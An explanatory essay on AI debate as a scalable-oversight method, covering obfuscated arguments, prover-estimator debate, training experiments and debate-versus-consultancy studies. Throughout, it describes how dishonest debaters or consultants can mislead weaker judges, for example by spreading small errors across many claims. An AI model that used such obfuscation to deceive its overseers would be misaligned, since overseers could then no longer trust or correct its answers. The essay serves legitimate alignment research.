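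Suppose a debate follows a ten-level obfuscated argument down to a single leaf, and the honest debater guesses at every split. The leaf is true 1,023 times in 1,024, and the dishonest debater wins in all of those cases. When a debate instead examines a sound argument from the honest debater, the honest debater wins. If a coin toss decides whose argument to examine, the judge is right about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

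The other rules don't help much. An honest debater who accepts a penalty to choose where to recurse in an obfuscated argument finds no flaw, just like a dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument. Cross-examination catches debaters who change the meaning of their words, but a debater can make an obfuscated argument while defining every term clearly and never contradicting themselves.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if a random search would be likely to find a flaw if the argument fails. An argument can meet this standard by being short or by being robust, meaning that it stays valid unless many of its steps are wrong. If an argument with 1,024 leaves fails only when at least 100 of them are false, checking 20 leaves at random will expose the failure about 87% of the time. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified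 by arguments that are short or robust enough.

This also weakens the case for using debate at all. If there is enough computing power to check every step, the debaters can write out their complete arguments and a model trained to imitate a human checker can read them. Debate was supposed to be better than this method for arguments too large to write out, but those are the arguments a dishonest debater can obfuscate.

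### The same limit in complexity theory

The proofs that debate can settle problems in PSPACE, or in NEXP with cross-examination, assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Such debaters can always find the error in a flawed argument, even an exponentially large one.

Barnes and Christiano wrote that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, debate can be trusted only for problems in the class MA. Nobody expected real models to have unlimited computing power. The hope, they said, was that models might have clever internal representations that made a problem manageable, and that debate would let the models unpack only the parts the judge needed to see. Barnes and Christiano came to think this was too optimistic.

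MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin, who is powerful and may be lying, sends Arthur a proof of reasonable length. Arthur checks it in polynomial time and may toss coins as he does so. This is close to the simple case in the 2018 paper, where a single helper gives the judge supporting material. Adding a second debater barely expands the set of problems that can be solved.

The second debater can still save the judge a lot of work. The 2024 essay *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a protocol in which one AI system writes out every step of a computation, its opponent points to one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest system needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem, even if its opponent uses far more. The protocol works because every step is written out and simple enough for a person to judge, so the opponent can find the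 error by reading.

The difficulty returns when a model's own steps are too advanced for a person to judge. Suppose a model solves a problem in a thousand steps, and each takes another thousand steps to explain to a person, so the full explanation has a million steps. Recursion seems to reduce this to two thousand, because the debaters write out the model's thousand steps, pick one they dispute, and explain only that one. But if the opponent can't tell which of the model's steps is false, all thousand need explaining, and the total is a million again.

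Models may often be in this position, because much of what they learn comes from patterns in data. Barnes gave Filan the example of a model that relies on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. The model could in principle claim that the rule had one success rate on the first half of the training data and another on the second, and invite its opponent to challenge whichever figure was wrong, but neither debater would retain enough of the data to identify the wrong figure. Experts have a similar problem with laypeople. Barnes and Christiano suggest that experts are justified in being 90% confident of far more things than they could prove to a layperson, to that level of confidence, in a reasonable time.

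### Objections from readers

Readers of the December 2020 post proposed several ways around the problem. One suggested that each debater write a detailed case in advance, in language the judge can follow, and that the other debater be allowed to quote from it. The honest debater could then point to a contradiction or an unsupported statement. Barnes agreed that this works and said it was close to how she imagined people would run debate in practice. But the debaters must write down the whole argument, so this method covers only problems in the complexity class MA, while the original hope was for debate to cover those in PSPACE.

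Another reader summarized the finding as saying that an expert can generally find a flawed set of arguments for a false claim such that the arguments don't immediately look suspicious and an equally competent expert can't identify the flaw. The reader found this surprising and wondered if it was peculiar to physics. Barnes said the summary was great, except that the arguments may look suspicious to the other expert, as long as that expert can't explain the suspicion to the judge.

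The same reader suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater's reasons might be impossible to defend in a debate. For example, an experienced physicist might sense, just from having done many problems, that one setup will get messy and another will be clean. She told Filan that in mechanics she might find an argument fishy because it used forces where energy would be simpler. In quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like, and most judges would be in that position on most questions.

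*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a more concrete way to expose the opponent. In the factoring example, the honest debater multiplies two primes of their own choosing and gives the product to a fresh copy of the opponent. If the copy confidently states that a range contains no factors when the honest debater knows it contains one, the honest debater has caught it making claims it can't support. This works only if the honest debater can create problems with known answers that the opponent can't tell from real ones. The essay gives an example based on cryptographic hash functions in which creating even one such problem is too hard.

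A commenter on the essay asked why the copy wouldn't just say "I don't know". The reply was that repeating this answer would count against the opponent only if the new problems were known to be about as hard as the original, and that nobody had found a useful way to formalize this. Commenters also disagreed about how common obfuscated arguments are. One pointed out that whoever makes such an argument has to spread a small chance of error over many claims, which is easy with factors but may often be hard, perhaps recognizably so. The reply was that weak versions are probably common, such as when a debater gives the best answer found so far and more work might turn up a better one. In most of those cases, though, giving the opponent more computing time would resolve the question.

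Shah (2021), in *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, was unsure whether the problem would matter in practice and thought general techniques for making models robust might solve it. Theorists have continued to treat it as serious. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls it the primary way debate could fail to reach the result a fully expanded argument would give. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) describes it as a major obstacle to earlier work on provably correct protocols. The best-known fix, proposed in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), changes what the second debater has to do and requires assumptions about how stable the argument is.

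### Did the ranking reverse?

The finding partly resembles a rank reversal. Recursion looked better than free text against dishonest debaters who dodged questions. It had this advantage because honest debaters knew where the flaws were, but dishonest debaters then found a strategy that removed it. These debaters were people, so an experiment without machine training can reveal a weakness that appears only when debaters try hard to win.

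There is no evidence, however, that recursion became worse than free text. Barnes and Christiano say that the structured rules don't cause obfuscated arguments, and they give examples from free-text debates. In those debates, it was harder to tell how much obfuscated arguments helped a dishonest debater, who could also win by being ambiguous or by drawing attention away from weak points. Both protocols may have become less accurate, with recursion still the more accurate of the two.

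The problem also affects iterated amplification, a related method in which a model learns to answer hard questions by splitting them into easier ones and combining the answers. Barnes explained in the comments that a bad split can include questions that the model doesn't know how to answer. The tree of questions may look just like a good one unless somebody expands all of it. So the finding gives no reason to prefer amplification to debate.

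How often the strategy works is also unknown. Barnes and Christiano write that dishonest debaters can "often" or "frequently" build these arguments, but they give no counts. Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy works. They had written some of the arguments, "eyeballed them", and judged that someone who practised could get good at the strategy. She did not think this should necessarily convince other people, though she felt pessimistic herself.

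One reader noticed that in the tree about the ball, the honest debater had doubted every part of the argument equally, as someone would who knew only that the conclusion was false. The reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaw. Barnes replied that they had not done so systematically and that she would be excited to see such experiments. Without them, it is hard to know whether the flaws were too difficult for any expert to find or whether these debaters missed them. The honest debaters might also have done better with different arguments, for example by giving several independent reasons for an answer so that one weak step would not defeat it.

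Barnes added that obfuscation might be possible for machine-learning models even if people "aren't naturally very good" at it. If so, experiments with people would understate the problem, and a protocol that worked with human debaters could still fail with trained models. But training might also make an honest debater better at noticing which part of an argument is wrong. The physics debates don't show which side would gain more from training.

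## Prover–estimator debate: a guarantee in theory and a test in training

Under OpenAI's rules, an honest debater loses to an obfuscated argument because they must point to the flaw and can't find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues removed that requirement in 2025 with a protocol called prover–estimator debate. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, estimates how likely each part is to be true, without having to say which part is wrong.

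The case for this protocol rests on a proof, not on counts of correct verdicts from actual debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out what would happen if both debaters played well enough, so their ranking of protocols doesn't depend on how skilled any particular debaters were.

### The rules

The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives its own probability that the answer is yes. Each round then has five steps:

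1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims. A fixed rule determines whether the claim follows from them, for example that all of them must hold, or most of them.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim. These estimates can depend on one another, so the estimator can say that exactly one of ten subclaims is false without saying which.
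4. A random draw from these probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, and the fixed rule turns the results into a value for the main claim. If that value differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, the prover gains the difference and the estimator loses it. If the prover named the wrong direction, the estimator gains instead.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.

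In the last round, the judge rules on the remaining claim, and the gap between the ruling and the estimator's probability determines how much the debaters gain or lose. The stakes grow by a fixed factor each round, so an estimator that the judge catches at the end loses more than it gained by lying earlier. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if its answer matches a yes or no sampled using the estimator's first probability.

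### Why the estimator can leave the flaw unfound

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims that must all hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which.

The estimator can say that the main claim is false and that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true, with exactly one false. These numbers are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from step 4. The prover still has to pick a subclaim and say whether 90% is too high or too low. If it says too low, it gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 in the tenth, which averages zero. Saying too high also averages zero.

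In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare this to reviewing code that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. A reviewer can say that it's probably full of bugs without knowing where they are, and the programmer may not know either.

The defence fails if the prover knows more than the estimator. A prover that knew which of the ten subclaims was false would pick it, say that 90% was too high, and gain 0.9. When a reader raised this case in the comments, Irving replied that the theory assumes the two debaters have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. He expected that a stronger or very different prover would make arguments the estimator couldn't defend against.

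### What the proof guarantees

The main theorem has two parts, completeness and soundness. Completeness applies to an honest prover that can answer every subclaim correctly and whose argument is stable, a condition explained below. On nearly all questions, this prover earns an average reward of at least (1 − ε)/n against any estimator, even one with unlimited computing power. Here n is the length of the question and ε is a small error tolerance.

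Soundness means that for every prover, honest or not, some estimator limits the prover's average reward to about 1/n times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. If the number of subclaims per round stays fixed, this estimator needs only polynomially more computation than the prover. A prover that always lies therefore earns roughly nothing, and an honest one earns roughly 1/n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that at equilibrium the prover answers more than a 1 − 4ε fraction of the questions correctly, provided stable arguments exist for nearly all of them.

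An argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of its parts can't add up to a large error in the conclusion. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives an example in which a claim counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on the subject support it. Suppose the claim is true, but a dishonest estimator gives it a probability of zero. To stay consistent, the estimator has to assign the papers probabilities that rule out a majority in support.

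If 50 papers support the claim, a single bad paper overturns the majority. The estimator can say that exactly one of the 50 is wrong and give each a 98% chance of being right. Its lie about the main claim is then as large as possible, but it is off by only two percentage points on any paper the prover might pick. If 66 papers support the claim, 17 of them must be wrong to overturn the majority. To tell the same lie, the estimator must give the papers an average chance of being wrong of 17/66, or about 26%, and the prover can pick a paper where the error is at least that large.

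The effect on rewards is easy to work out for a debate with one split, in which the initial reward is worth 1/16, the consistency check 1/4 and the judge's ruling 1. (The calculation scores each paper by its overall probability, as the corrected proof does.)

| Argument for a true claim | Honest prover's reward if the estimator is honest | Honest prover's reward if the estimator calls the claim false |
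|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support it | 0.0625 | at least 0.25 |
| 50 of 99 papers support it | 0.0625 | as low as 0.02 |

With 66 papers, the estimator loses at least four times as much by lying as by being honest, and the error in the conclusion is at most about 3.9 times the largest error in a part. With 50 papers, the estimator can cut its loss by two-thirds by lying, and the error in the conclusion can be 50 times the largest error in a part. The theorem limits the ratio of these two errors, called ρ, and the stakes have to grow by about that factor each round. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the definition in 2026.

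### The arguments that the protocol gives up

A dishonest estimator attacks the 50-paper argument the same way an honest estimator attacks an obfuscated one, by saying that one part is wrong but that it doesn't know which. The protocol doesn't distinguish between the two cases, so the estimator wins both times. Letting the estimator win is safe, but it means rejecting some correct arguments.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation and describe stability as a requirement for usefulness, not for safety. In comments under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but wrote that it should not be a "substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She argued that a judge could always be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Her original question was how to accept sound arguments that look the same as obfuscated ones, and she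 didn't think the new protocol solved her 2020 examples.

Her objection seems right for arguments in which every step matters. If a conclusion needs all n of its parts, its error can be as much as n times the error in a part, so a long proof is about as unstable as an argument can be. Barnes also acknowledged that her human debaters might have found more stable arguments by relying on independent lines of evidence.

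Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this can work if the prover can support each basic claim with enough independent pieces of evidence, because a majority vote over them makes the argument stable. But the protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent. Ten reports that all copy one mistaken source would win the vote, so a developer who relies on voting needs independence for safety as well as stability. It also isn't always clear what independent evidence would look like. Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, suggested testing debaters on whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, but could not say what would count as independent evidence there.

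### A stronger guarantee for the same problems

The soundness guarantee has two further limits. It holds on average over a set of questions, so the estimator may still lose to a false answer on a particular question. It also relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator then finds the best reply. The estimator's winning strategy depends on the prover's, perhaps in complicated ways, and may stop working when training changes the prover.

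The proof shows that a good estimator exists but doesn't provide a usable way to find its strategy, so training has to find it. The proof builds the estimator through a series of corrections, each of which requires the true answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that nobody could run this procedure. The bound on the estimator's size also contains a factor of 2^(2q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 16 for two subclaims and about a million for ten.

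*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) replaces the estimator's probabilities with random checks. The prover splits the claim into subclaims and labels each one true or false. The second debater calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those labels, using fractional block sensitivity, which is equivalent to the corrected notion of stability. If the sensitivity is above ρ, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise the second debater picks a subclaim at random, using weights from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim until the judge checks a final claim.

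If the prover labels 66 of 99 papers as supporting a false claim, at least 17 of those labels must be wrong, so a random pick finds a wrong one about 26% of the time. If it labels only 50 that way, a random pick might find the error just 2% of the time. With ρ set to 4, the prover loses just for making the second argument.

Over d rounds, the chance of catching a false answer is at least 1/ρ^d, which is one in 1,024 for ρ = 4 and five rounds. An honest prover with stable arguments never loses, so a single loss exposes a false answer. If the answer is false, repeating the debate about 4,700 times gives a 99% chance of at least one loss. By comparison, following every branch of a five-round tree with 99 subclaims at each split would mean checking about 9.5 billion final claims.

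This guarantee covers every individual question, and honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other one does. The second debater only has to solve a standard optimization problem and pick at random, and it doesn't need to know which subclaims are true. An ordinary program could do this, so the second debater may not need training.

The new protocol handles exactly the same class of problems as prover–estimator debate. The paper also proves that any protocol that can only question the human judge, without knowing how the judge reaches answers, needs a number of questions that grows at least as fast as ρ^d. So under these assumptions, better rules can't make it possible to check fragile arguments with only a few questions.

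If the guarantee depends so heavily on stability, a second debater may not always be necessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects that debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, one of which is truthful. It proves that a single system can convince a weak checker if the result would survive a small share of wrong human judgments, because the checker can then test a sample of those judgments. This condition is a special case of low sensitivity, but the method needs the whole computation specified at the start, whereas debaters can split claims as they go. Neither approach covers everything the other does, so these proofs don't give a single ranking of debate against its alternatives.

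### Guan and Hou's training runs

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to play prover–estimator debate. In the main run, both roles started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model with about a billion parameters. They debated proposed answers to multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark with passages that are often several thousand words long. Stronger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, served as the oracle, which checked the final claims several times and took the majority verdict.

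Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question in each batch. After every iteration, Guan and Hou updated the estimator to reduce its Brier score, which is the squared difference between its probability and the oracle's verdict. An estimator that always outputs 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores zero. They updated the prover every fifth iteration with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, so it received at most 20 updates. They also penalized the prover for drifting from the original model.

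Neither debater clearly learned anything. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60% with no upward trend, and its Brier score stayed noisy. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, with a few brief positive spikes. Its KL divergence, a measure of how far its behaviour had moved from the original model, stayed almost flat. Guan and Hou say a frozen prover would probably have behaved about the same.

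They also describe two trained baselines with matching budgets, a single model that answers directly and an ordinary debate in which a challenger chooses which subclaim to attack. They report no results for either baseline, and no accuracy on held-out questions for the trained debaters. They do compare the trained debaters with the same pair of models untrained, on 300 held-out questions. The untrained estimator's scores varied widely, and some of its apparently perfect scores came from debates in which it failed to give a valid probability. The trained estimator avoided some of the worst scores but did not steadily improve.

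Runs with models of three and eight billion parameters looked similar. The larger model's run took four days for 120 iterations, and the prover's reward hovered around zero.

Guan and Hou conclude that incentives and optimization have a basic mismatch, because a game can reward honesty at equilibrium without gradient-based training ever producing honest debaters. They say the failure is not merely a matter of scale. Such a mismatch could well exist, but these runs are weak evidence for it.

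The prover barely changed and earned no lasting reward, so it hadn't learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, although the paper's abstract describes agents converging to strategies that do. The estimator had an easier task than in the theory, because it trained directly on the oracle's labels for subclaims. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter run, it still gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even with the passage in its prompt. It seems more likely that the estimator couldn't judge the claims than that it had the wrong incentives.

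The runs also don't meet the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires an honest prover that can answer every subclaim and splits claims in a stable way, but the prover in the sample debate produced subclaims that had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. Guan and Hou list small models, shallow debates and the lack of any measure of obfuscation among their limitations, and say the results don't refute the protocol.

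Their planned future work would be a better test. They would first train the estimator alone until its probabilities were reliable, then train a prover against the frozen estimator, and only later train both together. If a capable prover then earned more reward while its answers got worse, the incentives would be the likely cause. The existing runs can't show a rank reversal because they test only one protocol and put the prover under almost no effective optimization pressure.

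### What a proof can rank

Experiments with untrained debaters measure accuracy under almost no optimization pressure, while equilibrium proofs describe debaters that cannot gain from further training. A developer will stop training somewhere in between, so a protocol that is better at equilibrium could still be worse at every practical level of training.

The reward for honesty can be worryingly small. In the October protocol, with ρ = 4 and five rounds, a lying prover may lose only one debate in 1,024. The proof assumes that the judge never errs on the final claim. If the judge instead errs 1% of the time at random, an honest prover loses 1.0% of its debates and a lying one about 1.1%. The honest prover still does better, but telling these rates apart reliably would take well over 100,000 debates of each kind. Any trick that made the judge a tenth of a percentage point less likely to rule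 against the prover would increase its reward as much as honesty does.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also considered this problem, and chose their settings so that a useful training signal appears after roughly n debates. Ordinary recursion with random choices would need about n^c, where n^c is the length of the full argument. For n = 1,000 and c = 2, that is a thousand debates instead of a million. They also recommend several estimator updates for each prover update, so that the prover always learns against an opponent that has had time to adapt. Guan and Hou followed this advice, but their estimator was too weak for the extra updates to make a difference.

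Kenton and colleagues found that larger models can learn from a debate reward, but their training runs used a proposer and a critic with no estimator, so they don't test whether prover–estimator debate keeps its theoretical advantage during training.

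## Debate against consultancy, from human debaters to tuned models

Between 2022 and 2024, several groups tested debate on the same set of reading comprehension questions, and most compared it with consultancy. Their debaters ranged from promising university competitors to language models trained by self-play. Debate against consultancy is therefore the easiest ranking to follow as debaters get better at winning.

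### A story that the judge cannot read

The questions come from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension benchmark that Guan and Hou later used. Experimenters keep the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses is right half the time. The debaters or the consultant can read the whole text. The judge sees only their arguments and quotes, which software checks against the original and marks as genuine. Hiding the text makes the judge weaker than the debaters, even if the judge is just as intelligent.

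Michael and colleagues used questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the text but every reader got right with unlimited time. The texts were old science-fiction stories, so general knowledge hardly helped. In 91% of debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

Parrish and colleagues ran debates on QuALITY in 2022, with people as both debaters and judges. They tried one turn per side in one paper and two in another, and neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues attributed their better results to longer, more flexible debates in which judges could ask questions. But human judges in Khan and colleagues' study were equally accurate with and without questions, so the questions may not have mattered much.

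### Skilled people and GPT-4

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including 250 of quotation. A consultant could write twice as much, so the judge got the same amount of text per round under both protocols. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue.

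A judge's score was log₂ p − 0.05t, where p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stopped immediately at 50% would score −1. Judges beat that score on average only in debates between people, where they averaged −0.89. Their averages in the other conditions ranged from −1.16 to −1.24.

When humans argued, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 argued, judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies, a difference too small to rank the protocols. Debate's ten-point lead appeared only with the humans, who were the stronger arguers.

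That 12-point swing has a standard error of about eight points, so it could be chance. The conditions also weren't fully comparable. Data collection began in February 2023, but the consultancies started only in June and the GPT-4 sessions in July, and the set of participants changed during that time.

The consultancy results suggest why the swing might be real. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges did worse when GPT-4 argued for the correct answer, rejecting it 26% of the time. They can catch a dishonest consultant in a clumsy lie but have no equally clear sign that a consultant is honest. GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest may have made it a poor liar. If so, consultancy did well with GPT-4 because of a weakness that training to win would probably remove.

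GPT-4 was a poor debater too. About 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people.

In 52% of the wrong verdicts in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. A more skilled consultant should be better at hiding that evidence, but in a debate the opponent can quote it. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that there may be strong dishonest debate strategies their debaters didn't find, and said that finding out whether they exist would take more optimization pressure than people could provide.

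### Selecting the most persuasive arguments

Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters and consultants, and made them more persuasive without training them. Their main method was best-of-N sampling, in which another model that couldn't read the story picked the most convincing of several arguments. Some models also revised their arguments after criticism.

To measure persuasiveness, the researchers ran a tournament with 20 such debaters and gave each an Elo rating, as in chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability 1/(1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)). A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of debates, and a lead of 400 points about 91%. The ratings depend only on who wins, so computing them doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

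Judges were more accurate with higher-rated debaters and less accurate with more persuasive consultants. In the main comparison of protocols, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy, and 60% without any help. Model judges were right 76% of the time with debate, 54% with consultancy, and 48% without any help.

Much of the judge's accuracy came from quotations. A GPT-4-Turbo judge was most accurate when debaters could only quote the story, less accurate when they could also argue, and least accurate when they could argue but not quote. The same order held for consultancy. Free argument made it easier for the dishonest side to mislead the judge, and genuine quotations limited this effect.

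### A judge that believed its consultants

Julian Michael pointed out a flaw in the 22-point gap with model judges in his 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The model judge believed consultants about 90% of the time, although half of them argued for the wrong answer.

A high consultant win rate limits the judge's accuracy. Let c be the share of honest consultants that the judge believes, and i the share of dishonest ones. The consultants' win rate is w = (c + i)/2, and the judge's accuracy is (c + 1 − i)/2. Since c can't exceed 1, accuracy can't exceed 1.5 − w when w is above one half. At a win rate of 90%, the judge can be right at most 60% of the time, even if it believes every honest consultant.

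Debate has no such limit, because exactly one of the two copies of a model wins each debate, so their average win rate stays at 50% however persuasive they become. Part of the decline in consultancy therefore follows from how win rate and accuracy are defined. Khan and colleagues added a point at 100% win rate and 50% accuracy when they fitted their trend line.

Some of the judge's credulity was also there from the start. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that an ordinary GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with consultants 72% of the time before the consultants had any consultancy training. Because consultants had a 50% chance of arguing for the wrong answer, a judge that agreed this often could be at most 78% accurate. A judge that took that chance into account would have agreed much less often.

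The ranking doesn't depend on this flaw, because human judges also did better with debate, by ten points. But the size of the gap with model judges and the steep decline in consultancy reflect GPT-4-Turbo's behavior as a judge as much as they reflect the protocol. A fairer test needed a judge without an initial bias toward the consultant.

### Training debaters on the verdict

In an early experiment at Anthropic in 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan used reinforcement learning to train debaters based on the company's Claude 2 model. He trained them on 1,586 QuALITY questions and tested them on another 500. Each debater wrote one opening argument without seeing the other's. Its reward was the difference between the judge's scores for the two answers, so it increased with the margin of victory.

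Radhakrishnan trained the judge on the correct answers while also training the debaters. The debaters' Elo ratings rose with training. The judge's accuracy, averaged over all the debaters, rose from 73.1% before it was trained to 77.7% after 50 training steps. For any given judge, accuracy had no strong relationship with the debaters' ratings, so the increase can't be credited to better debaters. The experiment also had no consultancy for comparison.

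Arnesen and colleagues separated these effects by training the judge first and then leaving it unchanged. They fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts from earlier experiments, which made its probabilities more reliable and corrected its tendency to agree with consultants. The debaters and consultants were eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 that learned first from existing transcripts and then by practising on their own.

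In each practice debate, the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side at every turn. The researchers played out the debate from each speech and recorded the judge's average final confidence in that side. They then trained the model to favour the speech that led to higher confidence, more strongly when the difference was large. If one speech led to 70% confidence and the other to 50%, the target was a preference of about 80% for the first. They trained consultants in a similar way, but with no opponent.

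Training raised the debaters' win rate against other versions of the model from 31% to 67%. On 433 test questions, the judge's accuracy in debates increased by four percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). Training also raised the consultants' win rate, from 36% to 50%, but the judge became no more accurate. The debaters' reward did not depend on the correct answers, so the debaters must have learned something that was both persuasive and useful to the judge.

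Trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had before training. Trained consultants quoted 70% fewer, though this drop was barely significant, and nearly all the quotations in their second speeches repeated ones from their first. The consultants' tactics also worked less consistently on another judge than the debaters' did. Across training checkpoints, debaters' win rates with the trained judge and with an untrained GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants.

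Arnesen and colleagues also tried to find out why debate did better. They tested two stronger kinds of consultancy, using the same trained consultants:

| Protocol | What the judge sees | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, written independently | 75% |
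| Debate | Both sides together, with replies | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point accuracy gap between single consultancy and debate came from letting the judge hear both sides, with no exchange between them. Judges were also as accurate after one turn of debate as after two, so they seemed to gain little from refutation. This fits poorly with the theory, in which refutation stops a liar. The remaining two points may come from training against an opponent, which discourages arguments that work only when nobody answers them.

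The training was lenient toward consultancy in one respect, because the consultants only just reached a 50% win rate, where the ceiling on the judge's accuracy is highest. Longer training might have led the judge to agree with them too often, as in the study by Khan and colleagues, and accuracy would then have fallen instead of staying flat.

### Tasks with nothing to hide

On QuALITY, an honest debater can help just by showing the judge a sentence from the story. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate also helps when the judge already has all the information. They used nine sets of questions, some about texts hidden from the judge and others on subjects such as mathematics, code, logic and science. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of equal or lower ability judged.

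Debate beat consultancy with assigned answers on every task. The results were weaker when debate was compared with a judge answering alone. On hidden-text tasks, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. On text-only tasks where the judge had all the information, debate gave GPT-3.5 a small advantage (p = 0.037) and Gemini 1.0 Pro no significant one, while Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with a debate than without.

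More persuasive debaters slightly improved the judge's accuracy on hidden-text tasks, but there was no clear trend on the other tasks. So the benefit of more persuasive debaters may depend partly on whether they have a text to quote.

Kenton and colleagues then looked at cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. In these cases debate lost its lead, and consultancy was more accurate on hidden-text tasks and about equally accurate elsewhere, although the models were as persuasive as before.

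This is because judges mostly believed a consultant whether it was right or wrong. Debate made them somewhat more likely to reject a correct choice and much more likely to catch a wrong one, so which protocol is more accurate depends on how often the adviser is right. In an invented example, a judge in consultancy is right 95% of the time when the adviser is right and 20% when it is wrong, while a judge in debate is right 85% and 50% of the time. If the adviser is right half the time, the judge is right 67.5% of the time in debate and 57.5% in consultancy. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, the judge is right 81.5% of the time in debate and 87.5% in consultancy. The two protocols are equally accurate when the adviser is right 75% of the time.

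Training could change the ranking again by changing which answers consultants choose. If consultants learned that judges were easily persuaded of some wrong answers, they would choose those answers more often, and debate's ability to catch errors would matter more. Kenton and colleagues did not train their models, so their results don't show whether this would happen.

### How the choice of judge affects the ranking

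Khan and colleagues found that better model judges gained much more from debate than from consultancy, which widened debate's lead. Two studies from 2026 suggest that the judge's ability alone does not predict whether debate will help.

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model was the debater and the weaker one was the judge. The judge saw the whole problem and a proposed solution. Debate added a critic to the proposer's defence of the solution. The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

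Debate improved this score by 14 to 16 points in three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two. One of the improvements shrank to seven points with a simpler prompt. Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. The critic's opening statement accounted for the whole benefit, and further rebuttals changed nothing.

In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better at telling right from wrong than the unaided judge, and the judge checked what the critic said. Neither was true in the other two pairs. For example, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts sampled from consultancies, but in only 16–31% of those from debates. In debates, it tended to summarize the disagreement instead of working out who was right. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and because both conditions failed together, it's unclear whether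 either would be enough alone.

Carro and colleagues compared human and model judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their human experiments had 507 participants in total. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

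This agrees with the earlier results from human judges, but the direct comparison is weaker than it looks. The group that read debates started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and it finished only nine points ahead. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 90 and 80 people, and a nine-point difference between groups of that size could easily be chance.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, debate did not beat consultancy. When the judge had no assigned beliefs, its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy, and by about as much after debate. The judge was then told to start from either a true or a false belief. Consultancy moved it away from that belief, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% when the belief was true and raising it from 11% to 21% when the belief was false. Debate moved the judge slightly further towards the belief it started with.

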